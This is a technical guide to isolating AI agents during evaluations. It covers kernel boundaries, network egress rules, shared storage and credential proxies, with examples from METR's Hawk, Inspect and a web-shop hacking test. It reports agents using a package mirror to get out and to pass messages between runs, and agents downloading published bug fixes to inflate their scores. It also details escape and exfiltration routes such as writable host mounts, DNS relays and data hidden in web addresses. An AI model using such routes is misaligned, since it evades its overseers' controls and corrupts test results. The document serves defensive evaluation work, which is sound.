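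Moving an agent's commands into a sandbox is the same kind of split, but most of the code that interprets the results stays on the privileged side. A team could go further by decoding archives, images and structured data in a separate process with no keys or network connection. The controller would receive only the small result it needs, such as a number or a flag of known length. This would not stop planted instructions, which affect the model rather than the parser.

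On Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, each task's Python code runs in the controller's process, and METR assumes that this code can bypass every check made there. The final check is therefore in Kubernetes, the system that starts containers across a cluster of machines. It examines every container specification just before use and rejects any setting that METR has not reviewed. METR acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a controller can still alter network policies and storage in the controller's own part of the cluster if the controller has permission to change settings there.

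### Folders shared with the host

An operator can mount a folder from the host, which makes it appear inside a container. This is a convenient way to provide input files or collect results, but if the agent can write to the folder, its changes remain on the host after the container is gone.

Suppose the web-shop team mounts its project folder in the attack machine so that the agent can save screenshots. The folder also contains the configuration file that describes the containers for each run. One agent edits the file, perhaps to get more memory or a network connection. Its own run continues as before, but the next run starts with whatever privileges the file now grants. That second run may begin with control of the host, even though no agent has escaped from a sandbox. AISI describes this danger and a variant in which an agent uses symbolic links to redirect a later run's mount, exposing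 other files on the host.

Since 14 October 2026, Inspect has rejected writable host mounts in Docker sandboxes unless the operator explicitly allows them. It accepts read-only mounts if the Docker and Linux versions are recent enough to keep everything inside the shared folder read-only. Teams can instead copy files into the sandbox at the start, or use storage that Docker manages separately from the host's folders. These checks do not cover other ways a container can get access to its host, such as extra privileges, hardware devices or a connection to the container-management service.

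A desktop agent like Cowork needs writable folders because users want it to edit their documents. Anthropic lets users choose between read-only access, full access and a mode that allows changes but not deletion. Its software must also resolve symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed, because a link inside a permitted folder could otherwise open a file outside it. Evaluations seldom need to share writable folders with the agent, since the controller can read the results out of the sandbox when the run ends.

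Memory files also connect one run to the next. According to OpenAI, an optional feature in its toolkit for building agents saves lessons from earlier work and gives the model a summary of them at the start of a later run. This is useful for an assistant, but in an evaluation it would let an agent leave instructions or answers for a later run, so each run should start with the feature off.

### Whose kernel answers the agent's commands

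The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program makes a system call to the kernel whenever it needs to open a file, start another program or send network traffic. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, so the strength of a sandbox depends largely on which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

An ordinary container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls go to the host's kernel. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default and allows the rest, so a flaw in the kernel may let an agent escape its container and reach every other container on that machine. By default, Inspect's Docker sandboxes run on the computer where Docker is installed. This is often the controller's computer too, in which case an escape would also reach the controller.

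gVisor puts a program between the container and the host's kernel. The program imitates a kernel and answers most system calls itself. An attack written for the real kernel reaches the imitation instead, so the agent would first need a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the kernel behind it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host and usually imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel completely is still inside the virtual machine, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the imitated hardware to get out. MicroVMs work the same way but leave out most of the imitated hardware, so they have less code to attack and start faster.

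| Sandbox | Kernel that answers system calls | What the agent must defeat to reach the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host's kernel | Low |
| gVisor | An imitation that runs as a program on the host | gVisor, then the host's kernel through a narrow opening | Almost none for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
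| MicroVM | Its own | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | Firecracker, one such system, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and a larger set of imitated devices | The start-up time and memory of a complete operating system |

According to Anthropic's performance figures, a task that mostly computes will hardly slow down under gVisor, but installing a large software package may take many times longer.

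Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because much depends on the quality of the hypervisor. AISI recommends gVisor over default Docker for models that may try to evade control, and says a virtual machine protects better still. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because configuration mistakes can undo either choice. On SandboxEscapeBench, a set of escape challenges from AISI, advanced models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations when asked to. Anthropic has found hypervisors and gVisor dependable across its products, and its worst failures were in software it had written around them. A team should probably choose a well-tested sandbox and spend most of its effort checking the mounts, privileges and connections it adds.

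Teams often run the agent's commands under an ordinary user account instead of root. This is worth doing, but AISI advises against relying on it, because a capable model may find a way to become root inside its container. The kernel boundary must still contain the agent if that happens.

It can also be hard to tell from inside a sandbox how strong it is. gVisor imitates some sensitive settings that ordinary containers lock, so a program may be able to write to a control that would normally affect the whole machine, but the write changes only the imitation. METR therefore advises teams scoring escape attempts to judge whether the agent reached the host, not whether it found an interface that looks dangerous.

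Strong isolation also hides the agent from its operators. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Standard and strict isolation on METR's platform

Hawk offers two levels of isolation, and the stronger one has drawbacks in daily use. The default is the *standard* level, unless the people who run the platform choose otherwise. At this level, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container that shares a machine, and therefore a kernel, with other sandboxes. The agent's commands normally run as root, and the task's author decides what the network allows. The container still has no connection to the container-management service, and it lacks the privilege that most container escapes need. Hawk creates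 a new sandbox for every attempt and destroys it afterwards.

According to METR, the *strict* level makes three changes. Programs cannot gain privileges they did not start with, and root keeps only six of its usual powers, such as switching to another account or changing who owns a file. The person who launches the evaluation decides what the sandbox may reach, and the task's author cannot add to it. The commands also run behind a kernel boundary, which is a microVM on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor on some installations and gVisor on others.

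Hawk refuses to start a strict evaluation unless it can apply all of these controls. It rejects tasks that request internet access when the evaluation allows none, and tasks that add test cases while running. It also rejects evaluations with human participants, because they have to log in to the sandbox through a connection that the strict level closes. Within one evaluation, a user can raise the level for a single task but cannot lower it.

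Most tasks run unchanged at the strict level. The exceptions tend to be programs that need something unusual from the kernel. Chromium-based web browsers build their own sandbox, which fails on Nitro because the microVM lacks a feature the sandbox needs. Programs for 32-bit processors also do not run there by default, which can matter in hacking tests that use old software. Hawk has a variant that runs them, with a somewhat weaker filter on system calls.

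Graphics processors (GPUs), which many machine-learning tasks need, are a larger exception. None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can give a program access to a GPU, so the strict level blocks these tasks unless the user sets `allow_gpu`. The part of the task that needs the GPU then runs in an ordinary container, where root's six remaining powers act on the host's kernel. The other strict controls still apply, and the task's other containers keep their kernel boundary. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or else using a dedicated machine.

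Users can also ask for Kata, which runs containers in microVMs and which METR has modified for untrusted agents. Its more restrictive modes record every program that starts inside the virtual machine and make each program wait until the record exists. METR tested this on half a processor with a loop that starts one program after another. It started about 35 programs a second when they had to wait and about 410 when they did not. At those rates, a software build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would take nearly five minutes instead of about 24 seconds.

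Both measurements come from the same kind of microVM, so the difference comes mostly from keeping the record, not from the separate kernel. It also shrinks when programs start in parallel. Eight loops running at once started about 190 programs a second in total, compared with 360 without the wait, and with 64 loops the difference disappeared. The slower mode may be worth using for a hacking test, because it gives investigators a list of what ran even if the agent's own account is false.

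In the web-shop evaluation, the kernel boundary has to cover both the attack machine and the web server, because the agent may run commands on both. If the team put the attack machine in a microVM but ran the server in an ordinary container, an agent that succeeded in breaking into the shop would move to a weaker sandbox, where its system calls would go to the host's kernel. When Hawk's strict level uses Nitro, it avoids this by giving every container in the task its own microVM.

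## Shared networks and indirect routes out

A microVM keeps the agent's commands away from the host's kernel, but the attack machine must still share a network with the target. The team needs to know what other machines are on that network and what each can reach.

A *direct route* is a network connection from one machine to another. An *indirect route* is a path to a forbidden destination through a permitted intermediary. The attack machine has an indirect route to the internet if it can contact an intermediary, the intermediary can contact the internet, and the agent can make the intermediary do so. The agent might need only an ordinary request, or it might have to exploit a flaw. A firewall usually checks each connection separately, so it can allow both connections in a route that the team meant to forbid.

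### When "no internet access" is untrue

Many package mirrors are caches. If a machine requests a package that the mirror lacks, the mirror downloads it from a public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on. The attack machine has no internet connection, but it controls what the mirror downloads. OpenAI used this arrangement for some tasks, disabling internet access but letting agents install software through an internal package service. The agents later used that service as a way out.

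A package mirror can give an agent the answer to a test even when the mirror works as designed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model to work as a team of agents, gives an example from tasks in which agents repair bugs in public software written in the Go language. The public service for Go packages supplies any later version of a project's code, including the repaired one. Copies of the project under other owners' names also contain the repair. The researchers had to block packages from the project and its copies before applying the general rule that allowed Go packages.

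The DNS service that translates domain names into addresses can also relay messages out. If it has no record of a name, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. A machine whose only outside access is name lookup can therefore send short messages to that owner by putting them in the names it looks up. By default, sandboxes on METR's platform, Hawk, cannot look up outside names.

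Under the reachability rule, the team must count everything the mirror can fetch as reachable by the agent. If the mirror fetches packages from one registry, the agent can get everything on that registry, including whatever strangers publish there. If the mirror fetches any address, the agent can reach the whole web. If the agent could take over the mirror, the team must also count every internal system that the mirror's machine can connect to.

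*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system for grading programming agents. The agent's environment has at most two ways out, a relay for model requests and a proxy for permitted websites. Firewall rules on the machine that runs the relay and proxy stop them from connecting to that machine or to private addresses, even if an agent takes them over.

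### Network rules for the web shop

Docker users list the containers they want, and the networks between them, in a Compose file. The web-shop team could write this one, leaving out the package mirror for now:

```yaml
services:
  default:              # the attack machine
    image: attack-machine
    networks: [shop-net]
  shop:                 # the vulnerable web server
    image: web-shop
    networks: [shop-net]
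  scorer:               # holds the correct flag
    image: shop-scorer
    network_mode: none
networks:
  shop-net:
    internal: true
```

The attack machine and the shop share an internal network, which carries traffic between its members but not to the internet. The scorer, which checks the agent's answer, has no network, but the controller can still send it commands through the container-management service.

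This file is slightly less restrictive than the layout in the first section because it lets the shop open connections to the attack machine. That doesn't add to the agent's authority, since the agent already controls the attack machine.

The line `internal: true` is easy to forget, and Inspect's defaults do not protect against leaving it out. If a team supplies no Compose file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. AISI warns that a custom file replaces the generated one completely, and that Docker then gives the containers outbound internet access unless the file disables it. A hacking test with a separate target needs a custom file to list the second container, so it never gets Inspect's safe default. If the team left the line out, the test would appear to work normally, but both containers would have outbound internet access.

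The same settings can mean different things on Hawk:

| What the Compose file contains | Inspect with Docker | Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about networks | The containers reach one another and the internet | The containers reach one another only |
| `network_mode: bridge` | The container joins a network that Docker shares between projects, with internet access | Every container in the run gets the internet, except those set to `none` |
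| A network marked `internal: true` | Its members reach one another only | Its members reach one another only |
| `network_mode: none` | No network | No network |

A file that is safe on Hawk may give containers internet access when a researcher runs it on a laptop. Hawk also cannot grant internet access to just one of two connected containers. If a file gives the attack machine internet access but puts the vulnerable shop server only on an internal network, METR has Hawk reject the file, because running it would put the server online too. A team that wants internet access for its attack machine must also allow it for the server.

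The team also has to block the cloud's internal addresses. On Amazon's cloud, these include the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. A rule about internet traffic may leave this address open because it leads to the cloud platform, not the internet. Hawk blocks it for every sandbox in its cluster, whatever the task's settings. It also blocks a second address, which gives credentials to containers, and the private network where the platform's other machines run. METR cautions that these blocks do not apply to Docker sandboxes or other providers.

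Even a network rule that works everywhere can fail to block requests to a metadata service. In some of Hawk's microVMs, software inside the virtual machine answers these requests, so they never cross the network. METR's *Security* describes a separate setting that turns off answers about the machine's region and zone. No setting turns off answers to credential requests, so METR gives the sandbox's account no cloud identity, and those requests return no credentials.

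The controller needs the same protection from incoming connections. On Hawk, it has open internet access because it has to call the model and install packages, so a route from the attack machine to the controller could become an indirect route to the internet.

### How Hawk handles one request

Suppose the team runs its evaluation at Hawk's strict level and permits two hosts, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, which supply packages for the Python language. The agent runs a command to install a package. Where the installation uses Hawk's own egress proxy, the request passes through these steps:

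1. The installer reads its proxy settings and sends the request to a proxy outside the sandbox. Hawk runs a separate proxy for each run. If the installer ignored the settings and tried to connect directly, the network policy would block it.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because Hawk has told programs in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.
3. The proxy compares the host with the permitted names, which must match exactly. Permission for `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`.
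4. It checks the method, the part of a web request that states what kind of action the sender wants. By default it accepts only methods meant for reading, with at most one byte of attached data.
5. It looks up the host's address and refuses to connect if the address is private or belongs to the metadata service.
6. It logs the request and sends it on.

Hawk checks names because the addresses behind them change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes, argues that rules based on numerical addresses are insufficient for the same reason. But whoever controls a permitted name could point it at an internal machine, so the proxy also has to check the address. SplitBench's proxy does this too, and it refuses a connection if the host named in its encrypted part differs from the permitted one.

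Some websites accept a header that changes how they interpret a request, so a request that appears only to read a page could change it. Hawk's proxy removes such headers. It also rewrites each path into a standard form before checking it, so that an agent cannot get past a rule by writing the path in an unusual way.

A team can add narrower rules that combine a host with methods and paths. For example, it can let agents copy one organisation's repositories from GitHub but block the rest of the site. If GitHub is an ordinary permitted host, Hawk already accepts the requests needed to copy a repository but refuses those needed to upload changes.

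*Avalon-M1* shows why a list of hosts may not be enough. After the researchers removed the later history from the repositories in one set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its published repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers did not randomly assign network use, so the downloads may not account for the whole gap. Still, a score from such a session is weak evidence of whether the agent could repair the bug itself.

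They could not always cut off the network, because some tasks had to copy repositories and install software during setup. So they used one policy for setup and a stricter one for the agent. Switching policies closes every connection opened under the old one, and the environment waits for the switch to finish before running the agent's first command. Otherwise, a connection left open from setup could carry the agent's traffic past the new rules.

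Hawk's proxy also breaks some legitimate programs. SSH, the usual tool for logging in to remote machines, cannot reach named hosts through it. Browsers cannot open encrypted pages on those hosts because browsers keep their own lists of trusted certificates. If a team responds by permitting the whole internet, most kinds of sandbox stop using the proxy, and the team loses the proxy's log and its limits on methods.

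### Where to enforce the rules

An agent that controls its sandbox can change any network setting that the sandbox enforces. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of programming agents under security restrictions, sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy on the agent's machine. A firewall rule rejects traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy. The rule works as long as the agent stays in that account, but an agent that gained administrator privileges might be able to remove it.

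Hawk and *Avalon-M1* enforce their network rules outside the sandbox, so root access inside does not help the agent change them. Hawk's most restrictive Kata network gives the microVM no network card. Instead, a small program inside it passes each connection to a proxy on the host, which allows connections only to permitted destinations. When the agent looks up a hostname, it gets a placeholder instead of the real address.

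Settings can also indicate that traffic is blocked when no blocking rule exists. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon uses to train programming agents. In one live check, all six sandboxes labelled to deny outgoing traffic reached the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the block, and these sandboxes had been created without that version. The service now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

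Blocking outgoing traffic may still leave a sandbox open to other containers on its network. In another check, an unrelated container on Amazon's cluster ran commands in sandboxes that could not open outside connections, because the service accepted commands without checking who sent them. Yan and colleagues point out that someone with this access could have changed files in a grading container, and so changed the agent's reward. They added a secret token for each sandbox and blocked incoming connections from unknown sources. With both the incoming and outgoing rules in place, the median time to create a sandbox was 3.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds without them.

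Hawk separates runs by giving the containers in each run a shared identity. A sandbox may connect to containers with the same identity and to any permitted outside hosts, but not to other runs. METR notes that this rule applies to the sender and warns operators not to assume that anything else separates programs in the cluster. A team that adds its own service to the cluster should therefore restrict who can connect to it.

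All of Hawk's ordinary outbound traffic leaves through one public address. Before giving agents outbound access, a team should therefore check whether any outside service accepts connections from the team's shared address without a password.

### Shared storage is a network

Two machines can exchange messages without a network connection if both can write to the same storage. AISI's instructions for Inspect include a configuration with two containers that have no network but share a disk volume. The sharing is deliberate and limited to one run. If two runs shared the volume, the agent in either run could leave a note, a program or a stolen key for the other.

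OpenAI's agents used their package mirror as a message board because their shared credentials let them write to it. A shared store like this makes scores unreliable, since an agent may have had help from another run. It also combines the runs' access, because one agent can use a key that another found. A team applying the reachability rule has to treat all runs that can write to and read from the same store as one system.

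Agents that cannot upload files may still be able to change shared storage. A cache keeps a copy of what it fetches, so each request may change its contents. An agent in another run can learn something from those changes if it can list the cache or tell whether a page was already stored. Removing upload permission closes the easiest channel, but runs that share a cache are not fully separate.

Runs can also pass files to each other through the model provider, because some providers let customers save files and all of a team's runs may use the same account. To prevent this, SplitBench's relay forwards only requests for model output by default.

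Reusing a sandbox carries its stored data into the next run. Amazon's service can reuse a grading container up to eight times to avoid the overhead of creating another. Yan and colleagues found that the usual commands for resetting a code repository do not restore the whole environment. Their software therefore compares installed packages, system folders, running processes and other items with a record made at the start, and deletes the container if it cannot restore them. It can still miss changes to anything it did not record. Hawk avoids the problem by giving each attempt a new sandbox with its own disk, name-lookup service and network policy.

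### Tools that run on the provider's servers

A sandbox's network rules do not cover web search and other tools that the model provider runs, because the traffic starts at the provider. METR advises evaluators to "treat enabling one as granting network access" and to leave these tools off in high-risk evaluations that are not about them.

Like a search tool, an ordinary model request can give an agent a route out. If the request includes the web address of an image, the provider may fetch the image. Operators of Hawk can have its model proxy reject such requests at the strict level, along with requests for web search, page fetching or code execution with network access. Images sent inside the request still work. The check applies only when the evaluation also uses restricted credentials, and it covers a whole set of tasks because they share one token for calling the model.

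In the web-shop layout, the controller writes the model requests, so the team can keep these tools off. The team has less control if the agent program runs inside the sandbox, because other programs in the sandbox can usually use the agent program's bridge to the model too. The relay outside the sandbox then has to check the contents of each request, because the agent could change any settings inside the sandbox.

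### What a permitted request can carry

Filtering limits where an agent can send data, but the agent can still send private data to a permitted destination. Docker states that its sandbox proxy restricts the domains a program can contact but does not inspect the content of the traffic. If a permitted site accepts uploads, an agent with an account there could upload any file the agent can read.

Hawk's limits on request methods prevent ordinary uploads to named hosts, but METR acknowledges that an agent can still put data in a request's path, query string or headers. A 40-character key fits in one web address. If each address holds 2,000 characters and each character carries six bits of data, a one-megabyte file would take nearly 700 requests. A limit on traffic could stop an agent from copying a large database but would do little to protect a key.

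Practical lists of permitted sites also tend to be long. *Permission Denied* uses a fixed list of 205 domain entries, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The entries include public registries of container images, and some cover every address under a domain. A list like this excludes most of the internet, but a team would have to understand what each site lets visitors do before relying on the list to prevent leaks.

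Houlamy and colleagues describe the underlying problem as network rules that allow a destination when the task needs only a particular operation there. A task may need to download one package, for example, while the rule permits a connection to the whole registry. Checking individual requests allows tighter limits, but the proxy must then decrypt the traffic, which makes the team's security depend more on the proxy. Such checks also cannot detect a message hidden in a permitted package name.

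### Supplying packages offline

The team can avoid this problem by putting everything the agent needs in the sandbox before the run. It builds the container images on a connected machine, copies them to the test machine and then removes the outside connection. Inspect's `--sandbox-prebuilt` option checks for the images before any run starts and stops with an error if one is missing. Some installations of Inspect also download helper programs at first use, so the team has to fetch those beforehand.

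Working offline can change test results. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with known solutions. Blocking outbound traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them (2.2 per cent), although the repairs were the same. Before training, Amazon's service now checks that each task's reference repair passes and an empty one fails under the task's actual network settings. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of container time per task. A team can use the same kind of check before comparing scores from connected and offline tests.

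Restricting network access seems to have little effect on how well agents do ordinary programming tasks. Houlamy and colleagues ran two agents on 180 tasks, twice in the original set-ups and twice in SplitBench, which turns off the provider's web search and restricts the sites an agent can reach. One agent passed 121 and 120 tasks in the original set-ups and 118 and 125 in SplitBench. The other passed 142 both times in the original set-ups, then 140 and 134 in SplitBench. These small differences can't be attributed to the network restrictions alone, because the agents solved each task afresh in every run and SplitBench also changed the grading.

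Hacking tests may be affected more, because an agent may need a tool that nobody thought to install. If it fails for that reason, the team will underestimate what the model could do with a normal internet connection. The web-shop team can reduce this risk by giving every run its own mirror with a large, fixed collection of packages. The mirror runs in a separate container on the internal network, with no connection to a public registry and no storage shared with other runs. An agent that takes over the mirror gains only packages it could already download. The team pays for the extra disk space and has to update the collection between evaluations.

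## Keeping credentials away from the agent

The web-shop evaluation needs credentials even with no route to the internet. The controller has to pay for model calls and save its results, and a larger test might also download private software. A key placed in the sandbox can leak through ordinary command output, so before the first run the team has to decide where to keep each credential.

### Four kinds of credential

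| Credential | Example in the web-shop evaluation | Where it should live | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Pays for model calls | In a model proxy or, in a small set-up, the controller | The model's replies |
| Keys for tools and outside services | Downloads private scanning software | In a proxy outside the sandbox | The results of approved requests |
| Infrastructure identity | Writes to the results store | With the controller, for one evaluation at a time | Nothing |
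| Planted secrets | The flag, and a password for the shop's made-up administrator | On the web server | The secret itself, if it breaks in |

METR keeps model providers' keys out of the controller because task code runs in the controller's process, where carelessly written or malicious code could read them. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, Hawk's controllers instead send their model calls to a proxy called Middleman, which holds the keys. Hawk also rejects evaluation files that set a model key. Users can still bypass Middleman by passing the controller their own key, but task code could then read that key.

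For the infrastructure identity, Hawk uses a token broker, a service that exchanges one credential for a narrower one. METR's *Architecture* describes how the controller presents its user's token and receives temporary cloud credentials that can read and write only its own evaluation's folder. Because a user may have access to many evaluations, the controller also sends a second token that proves which job it is. Operators have to turn on a setting to make this second token compulsory in every case. Without that setting, the broker logs a missing or mismatched token but may still issue the credentials if the user has the necessary permissions.

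The agent should be able to obtain only secrets planted for the test, and these should give no access to anything outside it. The team should keep a list of them so that anyone who finds a password in a transcript can tell whether it is part of the test or a real leak.

### Holding a secret and using it

An agent that holds a key can copy it, and anyone with a copy can use it until the key expires or someone revokes it. If another program holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf, the agent can use the key only while it has access to that program.

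A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without holding it. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes one for Hermes, an agent that can run its commands in a Docker container. The container holds a placeholder under the name that programs expect, such as `OPENROUTER_API_KEY`. When a program sends the placeholder to a permitted service, a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key. Existing programs work unchanged, and a stolen placeholder cannot be used from another machine because the proxy does not accept outside connections. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a similar arrangement at the hosting company Vercel, where the sandbox's firewall adds the credentials.

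Replacing a placeholder works only if the request contains the key itself. Programs that use Amazon's cloud compute a signature for each request with their secret key and never send the key, so the proxy has nothing to replace. If a user's Amazon keys are in the Hermes container, they stay there, and the software only warns about them. A proxy can avoid this problem by signing requests itself. Middleman signs requests to Amazon's model service with its own cloud identity, so nobody has to store a key for that service.

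Some agents do not work with a proxy. Harbor, an evaluation framework, has an optional mode that puts the provider's secrets directly in the agent's environment for greater compatibility. A team that needs such a mode should assume that the agent will read the key and create a separate one with a low spending limit.

A proxy prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. Suppose the web-shop team has a storage key that can read, write and delete files, and its proxy adds the key to every request for the storage service. The agent can delete all the files without ever seeing the key. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The agent's power depends on how narrowly the team writes the proxy's rule:

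- If the rule names only the host, the agent can read, change and delete everything the key covers.
- If it also limits the method to `GET`, the agent can normally read everything but change nothing.
- If it adds the path `/wordlists/*`, the agent can read only the lists of common passwords that the team stored there.

These rules do not examine the body of a request. Some services accept every operation at a single address and take the instruction from the body, so a rule that permits reading there also permits deletion. For these services, the team needs a read-only key.

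*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the network company Cloudflare, points out a similar gap in DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a key held by the client. The client proves it has the key with each request, so a thief needs more than the token. But the proof covers only the request's method and address, not its query or body. Silverlock's design therefore has the controller finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly what it checked.

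### One run through Hawk

Suppose the web-shop team keeps its scanning software in a private repository on GitLab and wants the agent to download it. The team creates a GitLab token that can only read repositories and gives Hawk these rules:

```yaml
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_requests:
    - host: gitlab.com
      methods: [GET]
      paths: ["/shop-team/scanner.git/info/refs"]
      credential: GITLAB_LOGIN
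      credential_scheme: basic
    - host: gitlab.com
      methods: [POST]
      paths: ["/shop-team/scanner.git/git-upload-pack"]
      credential: GITLAB_LOGIN
      credential_scheme: basic
runner:
  secrets:
    - name: GITLAB_LOGIN
```

Despite its name, `git-upload-pack` is the address Git uses for downloads. The credentials then move as follows:

1. The controller sends the conversation to Middleman with a short-lived token.
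2. Middleman checks the token and whether its holder may use the model. It then adds the provider's key and forwards the request.
3. The model replies with a command to copy the repository. The controller runs the command in the sandbox, which has no model key, no address for Middleman and no GitLab token.
4. Git's request reaches the run's egress proxy. The proxy tries the rules in order, and the first match decides. It adds the GitLab token in the `Authorization` header, replacing anything the sandbox put there.
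5. GitLab returns the files. The proxy removes any cookies that GitLab tries to set, since a login cookie could serve as another credential.
6. The controller saves the transcript with the temporary cloud credentials from the token broker.

The agent can copy this one repository but cannot upload to it or read the team's other projects. It also cannot print the GitLab token unless GitLab sends the token back.

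METR documents how that can happen. Some services have a page that shows visitors the headers of their own request, usually for debugging. If a rule tells the proxy to add the secret to requests for every path on such a service, the agent can request that page and read the secret in the reply, even though every component has worked as designed. METR therefore tells users to specify the exact paths that may receive a secret. A proxy could also search replies for the secret, but it might miss one that the service had encoded differently.

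A team can also expose a secret by relying on the order of the rules. Suppose an early rule permits `/api/open/*` without a secret and a later one adds the secret to requests for the rest of `/api/`. Hawk matches paths case-sensitively, so a request for `/api/OPEN/x` doesn't match the early rule, and the later one adds the secret. If the service treats both spellings alike and that page displays request headers, the agent gets the secret from a page the team thought it had excluded.

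### One key for 1,000 runs, or 1,000 keys

A credential's *scope* is what it permits, its *lifetime* is how long it works, and *revocation* ends it early. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* lists common faults in agents' access tokens, which often permit more than a session needs, may never expire, and are hard to audit. According to *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a stolen token in most schemes lets the thief do anything its user could do.

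Suppose the web-shop team plans 1,000 runs in batches of 50. Each run takes two hours and may spend up to $20 on model calls, so the evaluation takes 40 hours and costs up to $20,000. The controllers need credentials to call the model and save results. The team could give all of them one key with a $20,000 limit and no expiry date. Or it could issue a key for each run that has a $20 limit, can write only that run's results and expires when the run ends.

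An hour into the sixth batch, the key that run 300 is using leaks. By then the evaluation has spent about $5,500.

| | One shared key | One key per run |
|---|---|---|
| Money a thief can spend | Up to $14,500 | About $10 |
| Results a thief can change | Those of every run | Those of run 300 |
| How long the key keeps working | Until someone revokes it | One more hour |
| What the provider's log identifies | The evaluation | Run 300 |
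| What revocation interrupts | 50 runs in progress, and 700 that have not started until they get a new key | Run 300 |

If each run has its own key, the log shows investigators which run's transcript to read first. That run may not have made the request, since its agent could have passed the key to another run or an outsider could have used it. A shared credential, like the one OpenAI's agents had for their package mirror, cannot by itself show which run made a request.

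Separate keys help much less if one flaw exposes all of them. If the controller prints its key in every transcript, a thief who can read new transcripts has 50 working keys at any time. If the thief controls the service that issues keys, expiry dates offer no protection. In Silverlock's design, a renewed credential cannot outlast the task's maximum duration or regain permissions that the task has lost.

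Hawk falls between the two arrangements, because all the tasks in an evaluation share one token for Middleman. In one mode, the controller receives the token of the person who launched the evaluation. METR warns that task code can then read that person's history of model requests. If the person is an administrator, the code can also alter or delete other people's results. In the restricted mode, the evaluation gets its own token, which works only for the models declared in the evaluation file, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*.

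The restricted mode also makes misuse easier to trace. Middleman's log normally takes the job's name from labels that the controller adds to its requests, so code in the controller could presumably falsify those labels. With a restricted token, the job's name comes from a record that Hawk signed at launch.

Revocation can be slow because many services verify a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If METR removes someone from its administrators' group, the person's existing token keeps its powers until it expires, which by default is an hour after it was issued on Amazon's login service. Signing the person out everywhere does not end it sooner, so the only dependable way to revoke such tokens is to give them a short lifetime.

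An agent or intruder can also disrupt other runs by revoking a token they share. When a Hawk controller needs code from a private GitHub repository, the token broker issues a token that can read only that repository and lasts an hour. Each request gets its own token, because anyone who holds a GitHub token can revoke it. For public repositories, the broker hands out a shared token. If one run revokes it, other runs' downloads of public code can fail for up to five minutes.

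Short lifetimes also make long runs more fragile. After a Hawk token expires, the controller's first retry may still use the old one, so METR requires at least two retries. With fewer, a task can fail even though the renewal succeeded. Similarly, if a Hermes user issues new placeholders during a run, running containers keep the old ones and lose access until the user restarts them. A run waiting for human approval may need its credentials for weeks, and METR guarantees them for 30 days by default.

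### A key on a researcher's own machine

In March 2026, an attacker stole a model key from METR by asking an AI agent for it, according to METR's August security update (2026). A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a page that should have required a Google login. AI had written much of the page's software, and a flaw silently turned the login off, so anyone on the internet could use the page for several days. The attacker also added a login key to keep access to the machine. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

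METR explains why it took so long to notice. Its staff were used to evaluations that use enormous amounts of text and produce false errors about usage limits. Only some users could see on the dashboard when the provider was refusing requests for exceeding a limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The key's narrow scope limited the damage. METR separates keys for public models from those for unreleased models, models without safeguards and models that show their hidden reasoning. The researcher had access only to the public models, and METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information. By contrast, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had left a key to private models on GitHub. For two months, anyone who found it could have queried those models, which were apparently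 built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.

Hawk's protections did not apply to the researcher's machine. If a proxy had held the key, the attacker could not have stolen it, though they could still have made model calls through the compromised machine. The proxy could also have recorded those calls under the researcher's name and capped their cost. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited three weeks of misuse to $21,000.

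After finding the theft, METR revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and wiped the researcher's laptop. It has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and it reviews applications before researchers make them public. It also added spending alerts where possible and made its credentials expire sooner. The rules still depend on staff following them. Removing permanent keys is more reliable because it leaves no key to copy. Middleman can do this with several providers, which accept a short-lived statement of its identity from Amazon's cloud in place of a stored key.

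### The proxy as a target

A credential proxy puts keys in one place that would otherwise be spread across many machines, so an intruder gains more by taking it over than by taking over any one sandbox. Middleman holds keys for every provider that METR's evaluations use, and a serious flaw in it could expose all of those keys.

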